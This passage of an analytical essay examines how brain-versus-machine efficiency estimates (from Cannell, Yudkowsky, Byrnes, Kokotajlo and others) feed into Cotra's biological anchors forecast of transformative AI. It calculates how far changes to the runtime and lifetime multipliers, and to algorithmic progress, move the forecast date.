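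- **Backpropagation** finds an error only at the water output. With a learning rate of 0.1, it lowers the input weight and the water weight to 0.9 and leaves the salmon weight at 1. The outputs become 0.81 for water and 0.90 for salmon.
- **Prospective configuration**, in a predictive coding network, first holds the outputs at their correct values and lets the hidden unit settle where the total squared prediction error is smallest, which is at 2/3. The salmon output now has a positive error of 1/3, so the network strengthens that connection. With a learning rate of 0.3, which lowers the input weight by the same 0.1, the outputs become 0.78 for water and 0.96 for salmon.

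Prospective configuration corrects slightly more of the mistake and does less than half as much damage to the correct answer.

Song and colleagues found that this advantage carries over to learning speed. In a 15-layer network that classified pictures, errors fell faster with prospective configuration than with backpropagation, and the lead grew with the number of layers. Prospective configuration also did better when the network had few examples, learned from one example at a time, or alternated between two tasks. Its lead was particularly large when the team kept changing which label went with which output. In these comparisons, the team chose the best learning rate for each rule separately.

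Prospective configuration also explained some human behaviour that backpropagation could not. In one experiment, people learned to resist a push in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. If they then felt the "blue" push against a red background, they also changed their response on blue trials. A small network using prospective configuration did the same, but a network trained by backpropagation did not. The first network apparently did so because the push activated its representation of the blue context.

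These results support the idea that the brain's rule saves data, but the test conditions favoured it. Developers train large models on big batches of examples, which averages out much of the erratic learning that hurts backpropagation. The tests were also small. The largest used CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, and the rule's advantage there may not carry over to language models.

Learning from fewer examples may also not save computation, because the network has to settle before each change to its weights. If settling takes 50 rounds, and each round takes as much computation as one step of backpropagation, the network must learn from one-fiftieth as many examples to match backpropagation's total computation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that settling takes a lot of computation. They cite a later method that changes the weights during settling and runs at about the same speed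 as backpropagation, and they suggest that analog hardware could make it faster still.

### How close the brain is to physical limits

Cannell's case for the brain's efficiency rests on physics rather than on the brain's learning rule. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3e-21 joules of heat, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. Cannell argues that useful computation has to use much more energy than this.

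The first is wiring. Sending a bit reliably along a wire takes about 1e-19 joules per nanometre, by his estimate. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of fibres, or 1e18 nanometres, each carrying around ten bits a second:

1e18 nm × 10 bits/s × 1e-19 J = 1 watt

The second is precision. A synapse multiplies a signal by its own strength using charged particles, and their number varies at random. With n particles, the random variation is about √n, so the synapse can distinguish about n/√n, or √n, levels. Eight bits of precision requires 256 levels and so about 65,000 particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication takes 1.6e-15 joules, and 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications per second take roughly 0.2 to 2 watts. Since he puts the brain's consumption at about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit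 for a computer of its size.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view. He puts the brain's computation at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, and points out that neurons must pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of membrane before they can fire again. He thinks biology can do better, but only when evolution has had enough time. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it.

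In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell treats this as a basic mistake. Yet his own estimate of the minimum energy for a synaptic multiplication is also about half a million times the Landauer limit. The two disagree mainly about whether the brain needs so many particles for precision, as Cannell thinks, or is wasteful in using them, as Yudkowsky thinks.

Eight bits is probably too high. Cannell cites measurements of about five bits for an average synapse, which would take only about 1,000 particles. But his wiring estimate does not depend on precision, and by itself it puts the brain within a factor of 10 to 20 of the limit for the present layout of its fibres. A better layout could need less wire.

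Cannell also argues, less successfully, that the brain's circuits and learning are efficient. People can recognise a complex scene in a tenth of a second to a second. Each step between groups of neurons takes about ten milliseconds, so recognition takes only 10 to 100 steps, which he considers close to the minimum. But the number of sequential steps determines how long a task takes, not how many operations it needs, and a billion neurons working in parallel can do a lot of unnecessary work in 20 steps.

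For learning, he argues that DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level at Go after 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years. He gets the 40,000 from 100,000 training updates of about 4,000 positions each, but he miscalculates the total as 4 million positions when it is 400 million. That is about 4 million games, so by his own method AlphaZero needed 100 times as much play as the professional.

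### What natural selection could build in

Natural selection has also had hundreds of millions of years to shape how brains learn. On one view, which Byrnes describes in his later post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the brain's design is the product of something like training over millions of lifetimes. If so, programmers would have to reproduce a great deal of intricate machinery before they could match the brain.

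The genome limits how much detailed knowledge evolution can build into the brain. Its 7.5e8 bytes are 6e9 bits, or less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 1e14 synapses. Evolution can specify a learning rule, the layout of brain regions and some instincts, but it can't set most synapses individually. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the important design choices with some trial and error. But a short description can still be hard to discover, so the genome's size is better evidence of how much there is to find than of how long the search will take.

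Natural selection also favoured brains whose neurons fire rarely, because spikes use a lot of energy. Rare firing saves operations too, since a synapse performs no operation when no spike reaches it. Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3 save operations in a similar but cruder way, by using only some of their parameters for each token.

### What machines can do that brains cannot

A machine can succeed even if it is inefficient, because it can use far more hardware and power than a brain. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. According to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025), demanding mental tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest, whereas a developer can put thousands of copies of a model to work on one hard problem.

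Chips also perform about a billion sequential steps per second, while neurons fire at most about a thousand times per second. One fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by switching between their tasks, but adding slow processors can't make up for low speed when the steps of a task depend on each other. Machines can therefore use algorithms that would take a brain far too long. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum exists largely to compensate for the brain's slow signals.

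Programs can reuse one set of weights in many places. An image network can apply the same edge detector at every point in a picture, while a brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Sharing a detector across 10,000 positions means learning one set of weights instead of 10,000. This reduces the data and storage the network needs, but it still does the arithmetic at every position.

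Hinton's main argument is that models can be copied exactly. Thousands of identical copies of a model can study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so each gains from what all the others learned. People have to share what they learn through language, which is very slow by comparison. At three words a second and ten bits a word, a speaker would need about 17,000 years to transmit a trillion 16-bit weights.

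Training many copies in parallel takes less time but no less total computation, because each copy still has to process its own share of the data. Copying the trained model does reduce the training computation per worker. If training takes 1e27 FLOP and a million copies are then put to work, that is 1e21 FLOP per copy, a thousandth of the computation in one human upbringing. Every person needs a separate upbringing. Machines could therefore learn far less efficiently than people and still need less training computation per worker.

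### How good evolved software is

The arguments about heat and copying do not settle how many operations intelligence requires. Cotra's prior is that human-designed architectures are unlikely to be much more efficient than those that natural selection found. In a passage quoted in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she says she sees no strong reason to expect otherwise, and that evidence from other technologies supports this view.

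Yudkowsky thinks the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum, even before allowing for computers' faster serial steps. General intelligence is very recent in evolutionary terms, so selection has had little time to refine it. In an exchange quoted by Byrnes, he says he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got general intelligence running on a home computer from 1995. Such a machine performed around 1e8 operations a second, a ten-millionth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

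Chess supports part of Yudkowsky's case. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by Christiano that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than people do. Byrnes checks this by comparing AlphaZero's network, which he puts at under 50 million parameters, with a honeybee's brain, which has a billion synapses. The network is smaller in storage, but it reuses its weights on all 64 squares, so one evaluation can take about 6e9 FLOP, or as much computation as a bee's brain does in half a second. At 800 evaluations a move, each move takes as much computation as a bee's brain does in more than six minutes.

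A human player who thinks for three minutes uses about 2e17 FLOP, some 35,000 times as many as the chess machine. Evolution never selected people for chess, programming or physics. Christiano suggests that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's but designed for science might outperform people at it. It is uncertain whether science is like chess in this way, because science draws on much more of what a brain does well.

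Cotra and Yudkowsky are partly answering different questions, because her prior concerns the designs researchers had in 2020 and his percentage concerns the best possible design. An evolved algorithm could be a hundred times less efficient than the best one and still a hundred times more efficient than anything engineers know how to write. Yudkowsky argues that the amount of hardware needed for AI falls as knowledge grows, and that we can't learn from biology how quickly it falls or how much is needed now.

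### Running an algorithm without simulating neurons

Byrnes has a more specific reason to expect a multiplier below 1, which is that running the brain's algorithm directly should take much less computation than imitating its neurons. His example is a circuit of about 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity round and round, as some circuits do to control rhythmic movement. A programmer who knew what the circuit was for could replace it with one line:

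y = sin(ωt + φ)

Here t is the time, ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ sets its starting point. Evaluating the line takes around 20 FLOP, or 2,000 FLOP/s at 100 updates a second. Simulating 30 neurons at 1e4 FLOP/s each takes 3e5 FLOP/s, 150 times as much. Carlsmith's full range for a neuron's firing decisions puts this ratio between 1.5 and 15,000.

Byrnes gives a similar example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced its hardware almost perfectly struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher programs had run the same games well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Leaving out unnecessary detail cut the required clock speed by a factor of about 120.

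In his 2023 post, Byrnes argues that the brain has at most 1e14 synaptic events a second and that each corresponds to one FLOP. This gives an estimate of at most 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure. He lowers the upper end to 1e12 FLOP/s by assuming that running the brain's algorithm directly would take about 100 times less compute, though he says he is stating this without justification. He gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, after a few years of work to make the algorithm efficient.

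The size of the saving depends on what the brain's neurons are doing. Carlsmith had already left out most of the cell's chemistry, so his figure is closer to the rough game programs than to the perfect one. If the brain mostly multiplies signals by connection strengths and adds up the results, as Cannell believes, one or two FLOPs per synaptic event is already close to direct implementation, and there would be no shorter formula to find. The sine wave works well as an example because its 30 neurons are doing something simple, but a network that stores what a person knows about faces or French has no one-line equivalent.

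The argument also assumes that somebody knows the algorithm. Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that nobody knows it yet but researchers will eventually find it, though he says he doesn't exactly believe his assumptions. Cotra observes that companies could already have afforded to spend $30 million to $1 billion on a transformative model but had not done so. If Byrnes's assumptions are right, this is weak evidence, because nobody could have run an undiscovered algorithm. But a multiplier of 0.001 would then apply only after the discovery, and computation would no longer determine when a transformative model arrives.

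### Why an efficient brain is weak evidence that AI is hard

People often argue that transformative AI must be far away because the brain learns from little data, uses little power and works in ways that nobody understands. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the inference. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, asks what the brain would look like if a simple network ten times its size, trained for ten times as long, were enough. He thinks it would look exactly as it does now, and gives five reasons:

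1. Evolved organs are usually hard to understand, even when simple machines can do the same job. People built aeroplanes before they understood how birds soar.
2. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, restrict movement and make birth harder, so evolution had to look for cleverer designs.
3. A childhood ten times longer would give predators and accidents many more chances, so instincts are safer than learning everything from experience.
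4. Evolution was already testing millions of animals over millions of generations, so it got clever refinements almost for free.
5. An animal with no instincts might be highly capable and still fail to pursue survival and reproduction. Much of the brain's complexity may exist to direct its goals.

In terms of probability:

odds that AI is hard, given an efficient brain = prior odds × P(efficient brain if AI is hard) / P(efficient brain if AI is easy)

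If evolution would have produced an efficient brain whether AI is easy or hard, the probability of an efficient brain is close to 1 in both cases, so the brain's efficiency hardly changes the odds in either direction. Kokotajlo's other evidence is that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. This is a single case, and he calls it weak evidence.

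Kokotajlo argues that a network ten times the brain's size, trained for ten times as long, could be good enough despite its inefficiency, just as an aeroplane is useful despite needing far more fuel than a bird. Such a network has a runtime multiplier of 10 and a lifetime multiplier of 100, so his argument does not imply a small multiplier either.

Kokotajlo says a sound argument from the brain would have to show that AI needs some property the brain has, and that engineers won't figure out how to achieve it soon after they have enough computation. He thinks data efficiency is one of the better candidates. A model that learned to run a company very slowly would make expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it learned them. Researchers had also worked on data efficiency for decades, and the trend suggested that larger networks would still learn more slowly than people.

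The argument did not persuade him when he wrote this, and later results weaken its second half. EfficientZero learned many Atari games with about as much play time as the human tester had, and language models can pick up some new tasks from a few examples in their input. The first half is harder to dismiss because current models still do not learn a job over months as an employee does.

### Which quantities the arguments concern

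| Argument | Quantity | Learner it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation gives every weight a gradient cheaply | Operations in training | Machines, unless the brain has something as good |
| Models know more per connection (Hinton) | Storage | Machines |
| Settling before learning reduces interference (Song and colleagues) | Data, possibly at the cost of more operations | Brains |
| Evolution supplied instincts and architecture | Data | Brains |
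| Neurons fire rarely | Energy and operations | Brains |
| The brain is near physical limits (Cannell) | Energy | Brains |
| The brain is far from thermodynamic limits (Yudkowsky) | Energy | Machines, in principle |
| Weight sharing | Data and storage | Machines |
| Exact copying | Training time and cost per worker | Machines |
| Natural selection designs well (Cotra) | Operations | Brains |
| Evolved software is far from optimal (Yudkowsky) | Operations | Machines, with enough knowledge |
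| Direct implementation (Byrnes) | Operations | Machines, once somebody knows the algorithm |
| Crude designs may be enough (Kokotajlo) | None directly | Neither |

Kokotajlo's second and third reasons also suggest that the brain's lead over machines should be larger in energy and data than in operations. Extra energy use and a longer childhood are both serious disadvantages for an animal, so selection strongly favored brains that limited them. Selection favored using fewer operations only where that saved energy or time. The larger expected lead in data supports Cotra's decision to use a larger multiplier for a lifetime of learning than for running a model, because only the lifetime multiplier includes data.

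Theory is much less helpful for estimating the size of either multiplier. Estimates of the runtime multiplier range from Cotra's 10 down to the 0.0000001 implied by Yudkowsky's home computer, which is eight orders of magnitude lower. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about what engineers know. Cotra's figure is for the algorithms of 2020, while Byrnes and Yudkowsky describe algorithms that nobody had written.

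## How far the multiplier moves the forecast

In Cotra's method, a transformative model becomes affordable when the effective computation that a developer can buy reaches the training requirement. Effective computation is physical computation adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that needs a tenth of the FLOP counts the same as ten times as many chips. If effective computation grows at a steady rate, a change in the requirement moves the date by

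years moved = OOM of training compute / OOM of effective compute gained per year

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective computation to grow 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI's data show that it grew 10.7 times a year. These rates equal 0.56 and 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, so each order of magnitude of training compute moves the forecast by 1.8 years at the expected rate and just under a year at the measured one.

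Cotra counts an order of magnitude in the runtime multiplier as about two in training compute, so it moves the forecast twice as far, by 3.6 years at the older rate or 1.9 at the measured one. (Her unrounded exponent of 1.8 would give 3.2 and 1.7 years.) The table shows how far the forecast moves when her median of 10 is replaced by some of the values that other evidence suggested.

| Runtime multiplier | Basis | Change from 10 (OOM) | Shift at 3.6× a year | Shift at 10.7× a year |
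|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Cotra's efficiency factor without her discount for a smaller job | +1 | 3.6 years later | 1.9 years later |
| 1 | Christiano's survey, minus the part due to chips | −1 | 3.6 years earlier | 1.9 years earlier |
| 0.3 | Carlsmith's middle assumptions about vision | −1.5 | 5.5 years earlier | 3 years earlier |
| 0.05 | Shah's correction to the honeybee comparison | −2.3 | 8 years earlier | 4.5 years earlier |
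| 0.001 | Shor's honeybee comparison, uncorrected | −4 | 14 years earlier | 8 years earlier |

The figure of 3.6 is probably too high for Cotra's model. Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth in physical computation alone, and it doesn't fit Cotra's dates. Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it by 2050 takes 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or annual growth of 2.5 times. At that rate, changing the runtime multiplier by an order of magnitude would move the forecast by five years.

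### Shor's rerun of the model

Shor put the result of the honeybee comparison into Cotra's model and left her other inputs unchanged. This centred the model size on 1e12 FLOP/s instead of 1e16 and moved the median date from around 2050 to around 2035.

A model four orders of magnitude smaller needs about eight orders of magnitude less training compute, so with growth of 3.6 times a year the rule gives a shift of 14 years. Shor found 15, but the close agreement is partly luck. With growth of 2.5 times a year the rule gives 20 years, and features of Cotra's model make the real shift smaller than the rule suggests.

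Shor advised readers to move the median only to about 2045, because the comparison was biased against the bees and Shor was very unsure of the result. Someone who gives weak evidence a third of the weight of a firm measurement would move the median five years instead of 15.

Shah also arrived at about 2045, using a different method. Applying the rule to Shah's corrected multiplier of 0.05 shifts the forecast by about eight years, to 2042. Shah got the 2045 date by taking the corrected comparison at face value, before allowing for doubts about Cotra's method as a whole.

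### Why the lifetime multiplier hardly matters

Because the lifetime multiplier counts only once, a tenfold change moves the lifetime anchor's own median by 1.8 years at the older growth rate and by one year at the measured rate. The effect on the combined forecast is much smaller, because that forecast is a weighted sum:

chance of TAI by a given year = sum over anchors of (weight × chance that the anchor's requirement is affordable by then)

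The lifetime anchor has a weight of 5%, so changing its multiplier can't change the forecast probability for any year by more than five percentage points. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that Cotra's best-guess model gives a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Astral Codex Ten reports 50% by 2052. The probability thus rises by about two points a year near the median, so even a five-point change would move the median by only about two and a half years.

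A tenfold change in the multiplier has a much smaller effect than that. The lifetime distribution has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, so shifting it by one order changes the chance that the anchor's requirement is affordable by roughly eight percentage points at most. Because the anchor has a weight of 5%, the overall probability changes by about 0.4 points at most, equivalent to two to three months. The effect would be even smaller in 2050, when a developer in Cotra's model could afford far more compute than the lifetime anchor's median requirement. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also notes that the lifetime anchor isn't the most influential part of the model.

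The weight given to the lifetime anchor affects the forecast much more than the multiplier does. Suppose a forecaster trusted only this anchor, whose median is 1e28 FLOP after Cotra's adjustment for small training runs. Starting from about 1e23 FLOP in 2020, effective computation would reach that median in 2029 if it grew 3.6 times a year, and would have reached it in 2025 at the measured rate. People who disagree with Cotra about how efficiently machines could learn are therefore often disagreeing with the 5% weight she gave this anchor, even if they argue about the multiplier of 1,000.

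### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes steady growth, but spending can't keep rising at its current pace forever. In a 2022 discussion of her forecast, Cotra expected that if transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a model and would struggle to raise that spending quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project also expects growth in training compute to slow.

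If spending stopped growing, only cheaper chips and better algorithms would add effective computation. Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years and that algorithms improve at a similar rate, so effective computation would grow by a factor of 1.7 a year. Changing the runtime multiplier by an order of magnitude would then move the forecast by more than eight years. Because a higher multiplier pushes the date into this period of slow growth, raising it can delay the forecast by more than lowering it by the same factor would bring it forward.

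The mixture of anchors weakens the runtime multiplier's effect, because the multiplier does not move 25% of the weight and is applied only once in the genome anchor.

Cotra rules out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduces the probability of those up to 1e27, which weakens the effect of small multipliers especially. With Shor's model size, the short-horizon median falls from 1e31 to 1e23, so about half of that anchor's distribution is ruled out. The medium-horizon median falls from 3e34 to 3e26, into the range where she reduces the probability. Rescaling the remaining probability raises both medians again. Cotra adds that an anchor that loses probability this way becomes less credible overall, so a forecaster who adopted a very small multiplier should arguably also give the short-horizon anchor less weight.

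All these shifts are small compared with the width of the forecast. Cotra's model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100, a span of about 70 years. Her uncertainty about the runtime multiplier, three orders of magnitude either way, shifts the forecast by about 11 years in each direction, assuming growth of 3.6 times a year. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method he has heard but still finds it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

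### Whether later versions changed the multiplier

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. None of her reasons for the change was a new comparison between machine learning and the brain.

Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, rather than build a "virtual human" that could do any remote job. She expected the resulting faster AI progress to soon produce systems that could do the rest. She also expected a model for this narrower job to be "appreciably smaller", though she gave no new number. A smaller model lowers the runtime multiplier through its discount for jobs that don't need a whole brain, and leaves the efficiency factor unchanged.

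She also came to doubt that the first transformative models would need to learn new skills quickly, which made short horizons more plausible. She added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second instead of 32. By the rule, that difference moves the forecast by 2.7 years. She also corrected the price of computation in 2020. Large companies paid less than the rental price she had used, and with other adjustments a dollar bought nearly ten times as many FLOP as she had assumed, which moves the forecast by 1.7 years.

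Cotra disagreed with people who cited EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from two hours of play, as proof that machines could learn as quickly as people. She replied that the system spent much of that time discovering facts such as that the paddle moves left and right, which a person works out in 15 to 60 seconds. On that comparison, the machine needed 120 to 480 times as much experience. A commenter objected that the person already knows about things moving and being hit. The objection is fair if the aim is to compare learning algorithms, but a developer who starts from an untrained network still has to supply that knowledge.

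DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study pushed Cotra's forecast later. It found that, to get the best result from a given amount of computation, data should grow in proportion to parameters, not to their 0.8th power as she had assumed. The runtime multiplier therefore counts exactly twice, once through parameters and once through data. At 20 to 30 data points per parameter, her model with 3e14 parameters would also need 9 to 13 times as much data as under her old rule, which adds just under two years to the forecast.

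Several readers found it perverse that Chinchilla should delay the forecast, since it showed developers how to get better models from the same computation. The forecast moves later because Cotra fixes the model's size from the brain and then estimates how much data a model of that size needs. One commenter argued that the size should come down instead. An animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution may have built brains larger than they would need to be if data were plentiful. A smaller network with more data might then match them. If so, the runtime multiplier depends on how much data is available, and a forecaster who changes the data rule should reconsider the multiplier too.

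Davidson's model kept the multiplier. According to Alexander, it added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later GATE model used Cotra's method to work out the compute requirement. Both therefore rely on her assumptions about how machine learning compares with the brain.

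Other forecasters have dropped the comparison with the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's performance and the computation and data used to train it, to put a limit on the training requirement. This method doesn't use an efficiency multiplier, though it still requires estimates of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress.

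### Errors in the other inputs

Alexander blames most of the error in Cotra's forecast on algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 200%, or a threefold gain. Her other growth estimates were fairly close.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task nobody has yet achieved. Even without that adjustment, halving every 16 months is a gain of only 68% a year. Alexander says later research found that measured progress varies by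 an order of magnitude between tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement.

A forecaster can use the rule to compare this error with one in the multiplier. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years. Changing the annual gain from algorithms from 30% to 200% raises growth to 8.3 times a year and cuts the time to 13 years. A forecaster would have to lower the runtime multiplier from 10 to about 0.04 to shorten the forecast by the same eight and a half years.

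| Change to Cotra's model | Shift in the date |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 200% a year, not 30% | 8.5 years earlier |
| Runtime multiplier of 1, not 10 | 3.6 years earlier |
| Horizon of 1 second, not 32 | 2.7 years earlier, for that anchor |
| Ten times as many FLOP per dollar in 2020 | 1.8 years earlier |
| Data in proportion to parameters | Just under 2 years later |
| Lifetime multiplier of 100, not 1,000 | At most 2–3 months earlier |

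(All rows start from growth of 3.6 times a year.)

Spending and prices also affect the forecast a great deal. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's training requirements, including the multipliers, but replaced her figures for chip prices, spending and algorithms with figures from a 2022 tournament. The participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. With the new figures, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which delays the median by at least 20 years. Some of the superforecasters' inputs were already wrong by 2023, so they were poor guides, but the exercise shows that spending, prices and algorithms can move the date further than a hundredfold change in the runtime multiplier.

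Cotra gave the multiplier a wide probability distribution but used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved, which may have drawn attention away from those rates. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, thought the single values made her forecast overconfident. Alexander suggests that if she had used distributions for the rates too, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on them.

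Alexander goes further and argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

Alexander's own best example gives the reply some support. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth figures and got a date of about 2030, but also lowered the training requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, based on how much AI research existing systems could already do. The lower requirement mattered at least as much as the faster growth in that update. It alone moved the model's date from 2040 to 2032, while faster growth alone moved it to late 2034. Cutting training compute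 by four orders of magnitude is equivalent to cutting the runtime multiplier a hundredfold, although Crox did not get the new requirement by comparing machines with brains.

### A multiplier that shrinks each year

Algorithmic progress and the multiplier both measure how many FLOP machine learning needs for a job. The multiplier compares that number with a brain's at one date, and algorithmic progress is how quickly the number falls afterwards. If algorithms become a times as efficient each year, then

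lifetime multiplier in year t = 1,000 / a^(t − 2020)

With a gain of 30% a year, the multiplier falls from 1,000 in 2020 to 1 in about 2046, or in 2026 if the gain is threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also puts the yearly gain at about threefold, and attributes it to better data and new training techniques. At that rate, a hundredfold error in Cotra's starting value would shift the date by a little over four years.

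The runtime multiplier shrinks more slowly than training compute, because training compute grows with the square of the multiplier. Cutting training compute threefold each year is equivalent to dividing the multiplier by 1.7 (the square root of 3) each year, which would take it from 10 in 2020 to about 0.4 in 2026. This equivalent multiplier doesn't measure model size, since developers may have achieved the savings by using data better while keeping their models just as large.

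These gains may not carry over to a transformative model. Researchers measure them on tasks that existing systems can do, and the fastest gains may come on skills that developers can easily test. The multiplier also can't shrink forever, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. Cotra allowed for this by assuming slower algorithmic progress for the lifetime anchor. Hadshar quotes her as saying that an anchor that already implies a low requirement should leave less room to reduce it. A forecaster who starts with a smaller multiplier should therefore expect it to fall more slowly, which cancels part of the smaller multiplier's effect on the forecast.

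The base year also has to match the year of the evidence. A multiplier estimated from a 2026 language model already includes the progress made since 2020, whereas Cotra's 2020 figure does not. Applying another six years of threefold annual gains to it would count that progress twice, which would lower the requirement by a further factor of about 700 and bring the forecast forward by nearly three years at the measured growth rate, or five at the older one.
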